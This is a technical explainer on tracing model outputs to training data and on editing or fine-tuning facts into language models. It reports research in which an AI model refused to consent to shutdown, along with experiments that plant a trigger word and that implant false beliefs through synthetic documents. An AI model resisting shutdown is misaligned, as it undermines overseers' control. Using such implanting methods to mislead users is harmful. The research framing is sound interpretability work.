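The defence doesn't apply to every odd result. TrackStar's top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded was an advertisement for a podcast about comics and video games. Sindlinger and colleagues found that 22% of the most influential sentences for facts were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to the step that ignores the length of the gradients. In a text that short, a single name makes up most of the content. An investigator can nearly always think of a way the document might have helped, and so needs a removal test before accepting such an explanation.

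Text that does state the fact can also receive too little credit. Grosse and colleagues found that a passage had significant influence only if words related to the prompt came before words related to the answer. For the prompt "The chancellor of Germany is", a report that begins "Friedrich Merz became chancellor" might therefore score close to zero. The low score may accurately reflect how models learn, since they often recall facts better in one direction than in the other.

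Investigators can trace wrong answers the same way as right ones. For 28.5% of the questions their model answered incorrectly, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues found a passage in the top ten that supported the incorrect answer. Many of these answers were right in another sense. For example, the model put Victoria Park in the United Kingdom when the expected answer was Australia, but both countries have a Victoria Park. Tracing the answer "Olaf Scholz" would probably find similar passages, since articles from 2023 that name Scholz as chancellor were true when published.

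### Redundant documents

If many websites carried the same report of Merz's election, removing one copy from the training data would barely change the model, so each copy's influence score should be near zero. Removing all of them might still remove the fact from the model.

The standard way to score a group is to add up its members' scores. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that a sum can't capture interactions between members. In the one-parameter example, each of the two 1s has an influence of −1, so the formula predicts that removing both would raise the fitted value from 2 to 2.67, but the true value is 4. In neural networks, Bae and colleagues saw the error from the straight-line approximation rise sharply as they removed more examples.

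Repetition also weakens the signal from each copy. When the model gives a token probability p, the gradient is roughly proportional to 1 − p. If training has raised the probability of "Merz" in such a report from 50% to 99%, the gradient for that token is about 50 times smaller. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues suggest this as one reason TrackStar found fewer relevant passages for the most common facts.

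*Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) warns that a group's total can also mislead by hiding differences among its members. In its example, the scores of all three training values add up to zero, although each value clearly affects the fit. The paper also cautions against treating influence estimates as definitive evidence about individual examples. For the chancellor question, it would be better to collect all the copies and close paraphrases of a report and then test them together, ideally by retraining a small model without them.

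### Random variation between training runs

Training twice on the same documents produces different models if the starting weights or document order differ. *f-INE* (2025) reports that the loss on a particular text varies a good deal from run to run, which makes influence scores inconsistent, so a document that seems helpful in one run may not seem so in the next.

This also affects the tests of influence methods. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) separates two sources of noise in the linear datamodeling score, one in the retrained models and one in the attribution method itself, which may use random projections or a randomly trained model. If the two are independent, the measured correlation is roughly

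(true correlation) × √(r₁ × r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the shares of the variation in the retraining results and in the scores that are not noise. If half the variation in each is noise, even a perfect method would score only about 0.5. Researchers therefore often average the scores from several independent runs of the method. Averaging several retrained models for each subset would help as well, but costs much more.

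*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) argues that influence should be defined by how removing a document changes the whole range of models that a training procedure could produce, for example how often those models would answer "Scholz". This definition makes sense for a developer choosing training data. But an investigator wants to know about one particular model, and a document that makes little difference on average may have mattered in the run that produced that model. If the starting weights and data order survive, the investigator can keep them fixed when retraining, as Dai and colleagues did, which removes part of the noise.

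### What a high score says about origin and belief

If an influence calculation on the original model ranks a 2023 article first for the answer "Olaf Scholz", that is evidence that the article, or text like it, pushed the model towards the answer. It doesn't show that the article was the only source, or that the model would have answered differently without it. Grosse and colleagues found that influence is usually spread over many passages, with no small set accounting for most of it. Scores also depend on the model's weights, so those computed on a later model apply to that model's answer rather than the original's.

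The investigator can get a more specific result by setting f to the log-probability of "Olaf Scholz" minus that of "Friedrich Merz", which largely cancels the influence of documents that make every German politician's name more likely. The dates of the most influential documents also help. If the original model had answered "Merz" and these documents were forecasts from before the vote, its answer may well have been a guess. Reports from after 6 May 2025 would strengthen the case that it had learned of the election, especially if a model retrained without them gave a different answer.

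Influence functions don't directly measure what the model believed, because the formula contains the probability of some words but no term for whether the model took them to be true. For example, articles from 2023 could score highly for "Olaf Scholz" whether or not the model had stored the news of Merz's election.

Grosse and colleagues examined an answer in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passage was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a spaceship's crew prepare to leave their computer, Hal, behind. The researchers conclude that such answers come from imitating similar scenes in the training data, not from sophisticated planning. This conclusion about where the words came from is somewhat uncertain, because the assistant had been fine-tuned and the calculation used a model that had only been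 pretrained. It also doesn't settle whether the model believes what it wrote. People learn many of their sincere beliefs by repeating what others have written, and a model that borrowed a sentence from a novel could still treat it as true in everything else it does.

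## Attribution that follows the training run

An influence function uses gradients from a single set of weights. If those weights belong to a later model, its score can have the wrong sign for an output the original model produced.

The one-parameter model, which settles at θ = 2 on the training values 1, 1 and 4, shows how this happens. The gradient of the loss for the 4 is 2(θ − 4), and training moves θ in the opposite direction:

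at θ = 2: 2(2 − 4) = −4, so extra weight on the 4 pushes the answer up

at θ = 10: 2(10 − 4) = 12, so extra weight on the 4 pushes the answer down

The 4 raised the model's answer from 1 to 2. Suppose the developer then trains the model further on new values of 10 until θ reaches 10, and keeps only that version. An investigator who used that version to explain the earlier answer of 2 would wrongly conclude that the 4 had lowered it.

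A similar problem can arise with the chancellor question. Once a later model predicts "Merz" with high probability, reports of the election produce almost no gradient, but an undated page that calls Scholz chancellor may produce a large one. These gradients measure how each document would change the later model, so they are a poor guide to which documents shaped the June 2025 answer. A better method needs information about the training run itself, ranging from a few checkpoints to a record of every step.

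### Adding up the pushes

Each time training uses a document, the probability of the answer under investigation changes a little. TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, adds up these changes. Measuring them directly would mean knowing the question during training, so the practical version estimates them afterwards from saved checkpoints θ₁ to θ_k:

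TracIn(z) = −Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇f(θᵢ) · ∇L(z, θᵢ)

As before, f is the answer's log-probability, L is the document's loss and a positive score means support. The learning rate η sets how far each step moves the weights. The formula assumes that training used each document once between checkpoints, and it uses the next checkpoint's weights in place of the weights at the time the document was used.

On a small network that reads handwritten digits, TracIn's estimates of how much each training step changed the loss had a correlation of 0.978 with the measured changes. In a second test, 10% of another classifier's training images were given wrong labels, and TracIn ranked all the images by their influence on their own loss. More than 80% of the mislabelled images were in the top fifth, compared with less than half when influence functions were used for the ranking. The second test shows that TracIn can find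 odd examples, but not that it can predict the effect of removing them.

The results depend on which checkpoints are used. With an early checkpoint of the image classifier, the method found more mislabelled deer and frogs, and with a later one it found more mislabelled trucks. For the digit network, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than scores from the last checkpoint did, because gradients become small once the loss levels off.

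Unlike a removal test, TracIn scores each copy of a repeated report by that copy's own effect during training. The formula also produces scores for documents that were not used in training, so a high score is not evidence that a document was in the training data.

### Following each push to the end

TracIn treats every push as if it lasted until the end of training, but later steps can undo part of it. Suppose the one-parameter model starts at θ = 0 and trains on 1, then 4, then 1, with a learning rate of 0.1. Each step replaces θ with

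θ − 0.1 × 2(θ − x) = 0.8θ + 0.2x

so θ goes from 0 to 0.2, 0.96 and 0.968. The step on the 4 raises θ by 0.76. Without that step, the final value would be 0.36, so the 4 contributed 0.968 − 0.36 = 0.608 to the result. The last step had removed a fifth of the push, since 0.76 × 0.8 = 0.608.

Unrolling methods include a factor of this kind for every later step. If training used document z at step s and ended with weights θ_T, its contribution is approximately

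C(z) = −η_s ∇f(θ_T)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1} H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1} H_{s+1}) ∇L(z, θ_s)

where H_t is the curvature of the loss at step t. In the example, the single bracket is 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8.

This method also gives the correct sign after further training. If the developer adds 20 steps on the value 10, θ rises to about 9.9 and the 4's contribution shrinks to 0.608 × 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.007, which is still positive. The gradient at 9.9, however, is large and has the opposite sign.

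For a large model, unrolling would mean storing the weights at every step. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* with a method called SOURCE. They divide the run into segments and assume that the typical gradients and curvature stay the same within each. The factors then form a geometric series. For a model with one weight, a document with gradient g in a training set of N documents changes that weight, over a segment of K steps with curvature h, by about

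−(g / N) × (1 − (1 − ηh)^K) / h

Each later segment multiplies the result by its own (1 − ηh)^K. In a single long segment, (1 − ηh)^K shrinks to zero and leaves −g / (Nh), the influence-function estimate.

The formula also shows why later training may erase a document's effect in some directions and barely reduce it in others. In a direction where ηh is 0.2, 20 later steps leave about 1% of the effect, but where it is 0.001, they leave 98%.

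In experiments on regression, image and text classification, and language modelling, SOURCE needed only six checkpoints. It was better than earlier methods at predicting the results of retraining without groups of examples, especially when training had stopped early or had several stages. However, it estimates the average effect of removing examples over many possible training runs, not the effect in the run that produced the original model.

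### Differentiating through the whole run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the derivative for one particular run. They fix the starting weights, the data order and every other random choice, so the final model depends only on how much weight w_i each document i receives. If s_t is the complete state of training before step t, the chain rule gives

df/dw_i = Σ_t (∂f/∂s_{t+1}) · (∂s_{t+1}/∂w_i)

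where the last factor covers only the direct effect of document i on step t. The calculation runs backwards:

1. Start with the gradient of the answer's log-probability at the final state.
2. Load the state and the batch of documents from the last step, and calculate how a little more weight on each document would have changed the answer.
3. Carry the gradient back through that step, then do the same for the step before it, until the beginning of training.
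4. Add up each document's contributions.

The method rebuilds most states from a few saved ones, which uses less memory but takes more time. Each answer takes about three to five times as much computation as the training run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to handle many questions at once.

To test their predictions, Ilyas and Engstrom retrained models without random 1% samples of the training data. For an image classifier, predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. For Gemma 2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and earlier methods did no better than guessing. Accuracy declined as they removed more data, because even an exact derivative gives only a linear prediction.

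Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in a document's weight can't make the result jump. Many ordinary training procedures aren't smooth. One remedy is to treat the model's parameters after the first few hundred steps as the starting point, but the method then can't attribute anything to the data used before that.

These successes don't extend to a full pretraining run, even a small one. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. In a model with 86 million weights, the gradient grew by 0.4–0.5% at each of the 30,518 steps going back to the start of training. That compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵², while the limit for single-precision numbers is about 10³⁸. Almost 45% of the scores overflowed. Capping the gradient's size produced usable numbers, but their correlation with the results of retraining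 was only about 0.2.

Short stretches worked much better. In a model with 152 million weights, the researchers attributed four stretches of 100 steps, each starting from a saved checkpoint. The typical correlation with retraining was at least 0.86 in all four and at least 0.99 in three. In the smaller model, the correlation for a stretch of 400 steps was −0.08. Batch size varied along with the number of steps, so length may not be the only cause.

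An investigator could combine attribution with checkpoint bracketing. If tests on saved checkpoints show that a model learned of Merz's election between steps 20,000 and 21,000, the investigator could divide that interval into short stretches and search each one for the documents responsible. The scores would describe each document's influence on the model at the end of its stretch, and later training could still have changed that influence.

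The rankings also apply only to the run that produced them. When the researchers scored the same passages in runs with another random seed, batch size or training algorithm, the rankings had a correlation of at most 0.09. Patterns for whole types of data did repeat across runs. For instance, worked examples and simple sums were two to three times as common among the most influential passages as in the data overall.

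Even these patterns need careful interpretation, because both types were common among the most harmful passages as well as the most helpful. When the researchers removed all worked examples from a later part of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed random passages instead. A type of data can be essential even if many individual passages are scored as harmful.

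### Gaps in the training record

Most formulas for following a run assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient and uses them to set the size of each step. A document therefore affects later steps through these averages as well as through the weights.

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting error. They removed one example from a single step, repeated the rest of the run and compared the effect with the predictions of two formulas. The table gives the rank correlations.

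| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the right formula roughly doubled the correlations, but they remained modest for Llama at the higher learning rate. In tests on small image classifiers, the remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the removal and the end of training, so the documents seen earliest in training are the hardest to attribute.

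The AdamW formula requires the optimizer's running averages, which are public for OLMo but usually aren't released with a model's weights. An investigator without them who has an earlier checkpoint and the training data could approximate them by replaying some steps, since they depend mostly on recent gradients.

The data order matters too. In the example with the values 1, 1 and 4, the 4 contributes 0.512 to the final value if training uses it first, 0.608 if second and 0.728 if last. An investigator can get the order from a training log that lists the documents in each batch. Without one, they can still use SOURCE or TracIn with checkpoints, but can't calculate a document's effect at its actual place in the run.

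### Influence that changes during training

A document can help a model at one stage of training and hurt it at another. To track this, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, use a Bayesian influence function, which replaces the single set of weights with a range of plausible ones:

BIF(z, f) = −Cov(L(z, θ), f(θ))

The method estimates the score at a checkpoint by making many small, partly random changes to the weights, while keeping them close to the checkpoint and still a good fit to the training data. It records the document's loss and the quantity f for each version. If f is the answer's log-probability and tends to be high when the document's loss is low, the covariance is negative and the score is positive, which means the document supports the answer. The method doesn't need to invert the Hessian, and it works before training is finished.

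In the one-parameter model with f = θ, raising θ slightly from 2 lowers the loss on the 4, while raising it from 10 increases that loss. The Bayesian score therefore changes sign, as the gradient does.

The researchers predict that influence can change sign or peak when a model moves from one way of solving a task to another. Suppose the plausible weights fall into two groups, U and V, with probabilities π_U and π_V. The covariance between the losses on documents i and j is then the average covariance within the groups plus

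π_U π_V (μ_{i,U} − μ_{i,V})(μ_{j,U} − μ_{j,V})

where μ is a document's average loss in a group. The product π_U π_V is 0.25 when the groups are equally likely but only 0.09 when one has a probability of 90%. The extra term is therefore largest in the middle of the change. It makes two documents help each other if the change lowers the loss on both, and hurt each other if it lowers one and raises the other.

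They first tested this on a small network that learned the features of eight living things. It learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally individual species. Training on "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow" while it was separating animals from plants, but interfered once the network began to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" gave similar curves. The agreement looks slightly better than it should, because the researchers showed the settings of their method that best matched the retraining.

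A more direct test removed "dog" for only 100 passes through the data, starting at different points in the run. Removing it around pass 3,000 harmed the network's learning of "cat" the most, while removing it around pass 6,000 helped the most. Both points matched extremes in the influence curve. For "sparrow", the critical period came earlier, as expected for a distinction the network learns sooner.

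The same happened in language models. In a Pythia model with 14 million weights, opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training and then began to hurt each other. Influence among tokens that repeat an earlier pattern began to strengthen after about 128 steps and weakened after about 30,000. This timing matches earlier findings on when Pythia models develop induction heads.

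In another small model, Lee and colleagues gave these repeated tokens four times their usual weight for 500 steps. This made induction heads form sooner when it began at step 4,000 or 5,000, but delayed or prevented them when it began near the start of training. The researchers kept the initial model weights and data order the same, so the timing caused the difference. The test concerns a general skill, but nobody has shown that a model learns a single fact, such as Merz's election, in similar stages.

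Methods such as TracIn and SOURCE add up a document's effects over the whole run, and Lee and colleagues warn that effects of opposite sign can cancel out. A total near zero may be a fair estimate of the document's effect on the final model, but it would hide that the document was important at one stage and harmful at another. The investigator should therefore look at the separate terms before dismissing a document.

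### When only the final model survives

Outsiders often have a model's weights and some of its training data, but no checkpoints or training log. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that nobody can then go back and measure what a document contributed. They propose measuring how sensitive the finished model is to the document in further training:

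a(z) = average of [g(after further training without z) − g(after further training with z)]

Here g is the quantity of interest, such as the loss on the answer, and the average is over random orderings of the data. The comparison with further training on all the data is necessary because an unfinished model would keep changing even if no data were removed.

Sensitivity and contribution can even have opposite signs. This table compares two new training runs of the one-parameter model, both starting at θ = 10, one on all its original values and one without the 4. Each step subtracts 0.1 times the sum of the gradients from θ.

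| Further steps | θ with the 4 | θ without the 4 | Effect of the 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.20 | 6.40 | −1.20 |
| 2 | 3.28 | 4.24 | −0.96 |
| 3 | 2.51 | 2.94 | −0.43 |
| 4 | 2.20 | 2.17 | +0.04 |
| Many | 2.00 | 1.00 | +1.00 |

The gradient at θ = 10 predicts the first step exactly, but its prediction soon becomes inaccurate and has the wrong sign after four steps. Wei and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in tests on tables, images and text. Methods that multiply the gradients at the final weights were sometimes accurate at first but became less accurate with further training. Influence functions held up better but never matched the best results of the simpler methods.

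If the final model that produced a past output survives, its gradients can show which documents would still make "Olaf Scholz" more or less likely. A report may have little effect by then if the model has fully learned from it, even if the model first learned the fact there. If only a later model survives, the scores measure only that model's sensitivity to the documents.

### Recording gradients during training

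A developer can make later investigations easier by saving attribution data during training. Training already computes gradients and normally discards them. Traceprop (Nautiyal, 2026) saves a compressed copy of each example's gradient, a summary of the curvature, and a record of the source file. Investigators can then use this data to answer questions that nobody had thought of during training.

Nautiyal measured the overhead of recording while fine-tuning Pythia models with LoRA, a method that trains only small matrices added to the network. Recording added 2.6% to the training time of a model with a billion weights and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion, compared with 10.7% and 27.0% for the best rival configuration. A simpler version, which covers only the last block of the network and omits the curvature, added at most about 1% and stored 2 kilobytes per example, or 2 gigabytes for a million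 examples.

The evidence that the scores are accurate is weaker. On a small transformer, they correlated at 0.64 with the results of retraining, the same as the best competing method. On a fine-tuned Pythia model with 160 million weights, no method's correlation exceeded about 0.07, probably because the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining and hardly depended on any single new example. In a test of finding mislabelled examples, the basic score did no better than ranking examples by gradient size.

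Recorded gradients have limits that better accuracy would not remove. They show how each example changed the weights at the time, but not how later training steps altered that effect. An investigator also needs the original weights, or something close to them, to compute the gradient for the answer in question. And the developer must have turned on recording before training, so the method can't be used on a model that was trained without it.

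### Several stages of training

An ordinary influence function that covers all of a chatbot's training stages assumes that the final weights are the best fit to all the data. Bae and colleagues point out that this assumption fails if later training has made the model forget some of what it learned earlier. SOURCE can treat each stage as a separate segment, with its own learning rate and curvature.

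Attribution that covers only the last training stage can miss a major cause. *MathaMAGICal* pretrained one small model on web text and another on code, with no arithmetic exercises in either dataset, and then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of 200 test problems, and the one pretrained on web text solved 26. Attribution within the arithmetic stage was almost perfect for both models, with correlations above 0.99, but it could not show the effect of the pretraining data.

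For the chancellor question, a calculation limited to fine-tuning might find examples that taught the model to answer such questions in one short sentence. Those examples could affect whether the model said "Olaf Scholz" or "Friedrich Merz" without containing either name. The model probably learned about both men during pretraining.

### When the model writes its own training data

A model in reinforcement learning trains on its own answers, so removing a document from pretraining could change those answers, their rewards and all later training. A formula that holds the recorded answers fixed leaves out this part of the document's effect. Even to attribute a behaviour to the recorded answers, an investigator needs their full text, their rewards and the model's weights at the time.

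*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether attribution could find a cause planted by the researcher. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights was first given ten examples linking the invented word "frobnitz" to the reply "QZXBT". Reinforcement learning then gave extra reward to some answers containing "QZXBT" during its first 200 steps. An earlier, closely matched experiment had shown that these boosted answers contributed to the habit of replying "QZXBT". Removing them and retraining weakened the habit in all three runs, while removing random answers had no effect.

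Standard attribution methods found the boosted answers at four to five times the rate expected by chance, but ranking the training steps by gradient size alone, without considering the behaviour, did about as well. The training algorithm learns by comparing several answers to the same prompt, so it makes no update when all of them get the same reward. The planted bonus created differences in reward and therefore larger gradients. The methods had found the steps where the model was learning something, but not the answers that taught it to write "QZXBT".

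Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each answer and corrected for the text's fluency. The results varied even when the model stayed the same. A method based on gradient direction had an AUC of 0.624 on one set of answers from the second run's checkpoint, which looked better than chance. The AUC fell to 0.526 on a fresh set from the same checkpoint, indistinguishable from chance.

In all three runs, the gradient for the "QZXBT" tokens pointed in a similar direction to a target gradient built from places where the model had used the word in its replies. Those few tokens contributed too little to stand out in the gradient for the whole answer, so attribution to particular tokens may work better than attribution to whole answers.

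Poor record-keeping also limited the experiment. The training logs contained hashes of the model's answers instead of the text, so Nautiyal had to generate new answers from a saved checkpoint. A hash can confirm that a surviving answer is the one used in training, but nobody can recover an answer from its hash.

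## How editing and fine-tuning change knowledge

If a chatbot still names Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor, its developer can correct it without training a new model, by editing a few of its weights directly or fine-tuning it on text about Friedrich Merz. An investigator who has only the corrected model needs to know what else the correction changed, or they may mistake its side effects for things the original model knew.

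### Rank-one editing

The best-known editing method is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, retrieves facts. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject's tokens. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then kept the noise but restored one activation at a time to its original value. Restoring the layer 15 activation at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Most of the effect came from the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, which process each token separately.

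ROME treats one matrix W in such a layer as a store of keys and values. The layer first turns the subject into a list of numbers k, the key. W then converts the key into another list, v = Wk, which carries what the model recalls about the subject. Changing Germany's chancellor from Scholz to Merz takes three steps:

1. *Find the key.* Run 50 short random texts that end in "Germany" through the model, record the key at the last token and take the average, k\*.
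2. *Find the new value.* Search for a list v\* that makes "Friedrich Merz" the likely continuation of "The chancellor of Germany is" when it replaces the layer's output at "Germany". A penalty keeps the predictions after "Germany is a" close to what they were, so that the model still treats Germany as a country.
3. *Change the matrix.* Adjust W so that it turns k\* into v\* while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

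The new matrix is

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C summarises how strongly other keys use each number, and the researchers estimate it from Wikipedia text. The added term is a column multiplied by a row, which makes it a rank-one matrix.

Suppose keys have only two numbers and the value is a single number, where −3 leads to "Scholz" and 3 to "Merz". Let the key for Germany be (1, 1) and W be (−2, −1), so that Wk\* = −3. Other subjects use the first number much more than the second, so C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k\* = (1/9, 1), and

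Ŵ = (−2, −1) + 6 × (0.1, 0.9) = (−1.4, 4.4)

The key for Germany now gives 3. The output for a subject with the key (1, 0) moves only from −2 to −1.4, but the output for one with the key (0, 1) moves from −1 to 4.4. C makes the edit depend less on the numbers in the key that many subjects use, so it mostly affects subjects that share the rarer ones.

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, inserts thousands at once and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit also collects keys for knowledge that should stay the same and allows only changes that leave the outputs for those keys unchanged (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*). In the example, protecting the key (1, 0) would put the whole change on the second number and give (−2, 5). Germany's key still produces 3, and the protected key still produces −2. The guarantee covers only the sample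 of keys chosen for protection.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of deliberately false statements. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more likely than the old one in practically every case, and for 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the right answer was still the more likely one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer on the same statements did worse, scoring 87.9% on reworded prompts and only 40.4% on similar subjects. Editing therefore looked precise in 2022, but it has done much worse on harder tests.

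### Old facts around a new answer

Even in the original tests, edits worked in only one direction. The edit above changes what the model recalls at "Germany", but a question about what office Friedrich Merz holds uses the key for Merz, which the edit didn't target.

When an edit changes who a model says is chancellor, related facts should change too, such as the chancellor's party. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) named these consequences ripple effects and found that editing methods often failed to produce them. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied the same test to two models that write by filling in masked tokens instead of working from left to right. Accuracy on facts that follow logically from an edit was 33% for one model and 50% for the other, based on only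 nine and eight edits respectively.

An edited model can also give the new answer where it is wrong. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, describe a model edited to say that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English instead of French. The edited model also completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". The performance of all nine editing methods they tested collapsed on negated prompts like this in all four datasets, and it dropped sharply when the model was asked whether the new fact was true or false. Even models edited with "is not English" tended to answer "English".

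They conclude that editing mainly ties the subject's name to the new answer, and that the words between them have little effect. This fits how ROME works. The model processes "Darrieux" before it reaches "is not", so the edited layer supplies the same value with or without the negation, and later layers would have to correct for it.

After an edit of this kind, a later model might output that Merz is chancellor, that the chancellor is a Social Democrat and that Merz leads the opposition. Quite possibly the edit alone produced this combination, and no earlier model had it. But an investigator could easily attribute it to training around the time of the election, when old and new reports were both in circulation.

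An edited model can also return to its old answer. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding text before questions that edited models had answered with the new fact. One kind of prefix was a question such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?", and another was a Wikipedia summary about the old answer. With the Wikipedia summary, Llama 3 8B returned to the old answer in 55% of cases after ROME edits and 73% after AlphaEdit edits. These rates don't apply to edits in general, because the researchers had selected cases that were vulnerable to this kind of attack.

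The prefixes name the old answer, so the model could be copying it from the prompt. Xie and colleagues have some evidence against this. They traced the returning answer to particular attention components in later layers, which ROME doesn't edit, and found information about the old answer in the weights of those components. A useful control would be a prefix about a wrong answer that the model never gave, such as Angela Merkel for the chancellor question. If the model then said "Merkel", copying would be the better explanation.

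### Damage to unrelated facts

Edits can also change a model's outputs about facts unrelated to the edited subject. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict which facts would be affected. They collected 11,427 facts and, for each, recorded the activation at the last token of the subject in one middle layer. They then edited one fact and measured how much the model's output changed for another, using 1,000 pairs of facts, three models and five editing methods. The change tended to be larger when the two activations had been more similar before the edit, with rank correlations between 0.70 and 0.92.

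This would happen because, as the small example above shows, a subject moves in proportion to how much its key overlaps with the edited one. The correlations may be somewhat inflated, though, because the researchers chose the pairs to cover a wide range of effect sizes, which tends to raise correlations.

Some damage from editing appears only in longer text. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a model edited with ROME, where the target facts included Tirana being the capital of Albania. On unrelated prompts, the edited model drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and it often described entertainers as political figures. A conventional test based on the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" had shown almost no change.

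The problem grows with the number of edits. Suresh and Hariharan applied up to 10,000 sequential AlphaEdit edits to four models. The table shows the share of edited facts for which the model preferred the new answer to the old one. Choosing at random would give 50%.

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
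| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |

The researchers don't know whether GPT-J's recovery is real or a fault in the measurement. The decline in general ability is easier to interpret. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. How well the method works also depends on the model's architecture. It had failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2 by 2,000 edits. For Gemma 2, this may be because the model rescales the output of each feed-forward layer, which distorts the inserted value.

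Even the high scores after a few edits are partly due to how the models are tested. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, took questions that Llama 2 7B had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers one at a time and then asked the questions in the ordinary way. Across six methods, the edited models answered 38.5% correctly, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. Those tests supply the earlier tokens of the right answer as the model writes, and they cut the response off at the length of that answer, which hides any later mistakes. For example, when asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, an edited model wrote "April 1st" but continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd".

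When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence, average success fell to about 10%. A version of fine-tuning had the highest success rate, 40.5%, but the models it produced scored between 0.4% and 20.4% on a test of unrelated facts. In a smaller experiment with MEMIT, they edited 100 facts in five batches and retested the earlier batches each time. Success on the first batch fell quickly as they added later ones.

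If a heavily edited model can't name the chancellor, the original model may still have been able to. A developer could have corrected the answer in June and then damaged it in July by editing facts about football clubs. The investigator therefore needs the complete list of edits, including those on other subjects.

### Training on documents that assert a claim

Fine-tuning usually changes many more weights than an edit does, and the result depends heavily on the training text. A model trained on one fixed sentence may learn little beyond that sentence, and in the Qwen3 experiment with twenty invented facts, the model retained far more after training on varied examples. Synthetic document fine-tuning uses much more varied text. A language model generates thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if a claim were true, and the developer continues training on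 them as if they were pretraining text.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models hold claims learned this way. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each. The facts ranged from invented news to an inverse cube law of gravity. For comparison, they tried AlphaEdit and the most effective of 20 persuasive system prompts.

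One set of tests checked whether the model used a claim when not asked about it directly. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, or estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Models trained on synthetic documents and models given the claim in a prompt both passed most of these tests, but models edited with AlphaEdit did poorly. The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because the researchers had to break each detailed story into one-sentence edits.

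In another set of tests, the researchers either told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles, or had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Beliefs instilled by prompting often collapsed, while those instilled by training on synthetic documents mostly held, and the models sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. In Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made no consistent difference.

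Claims that contradict basic knowledge were weaker. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it. There is no single answer to whether that model believes the law, which is a good reason to test a belief in several ways before attributing it to a model.

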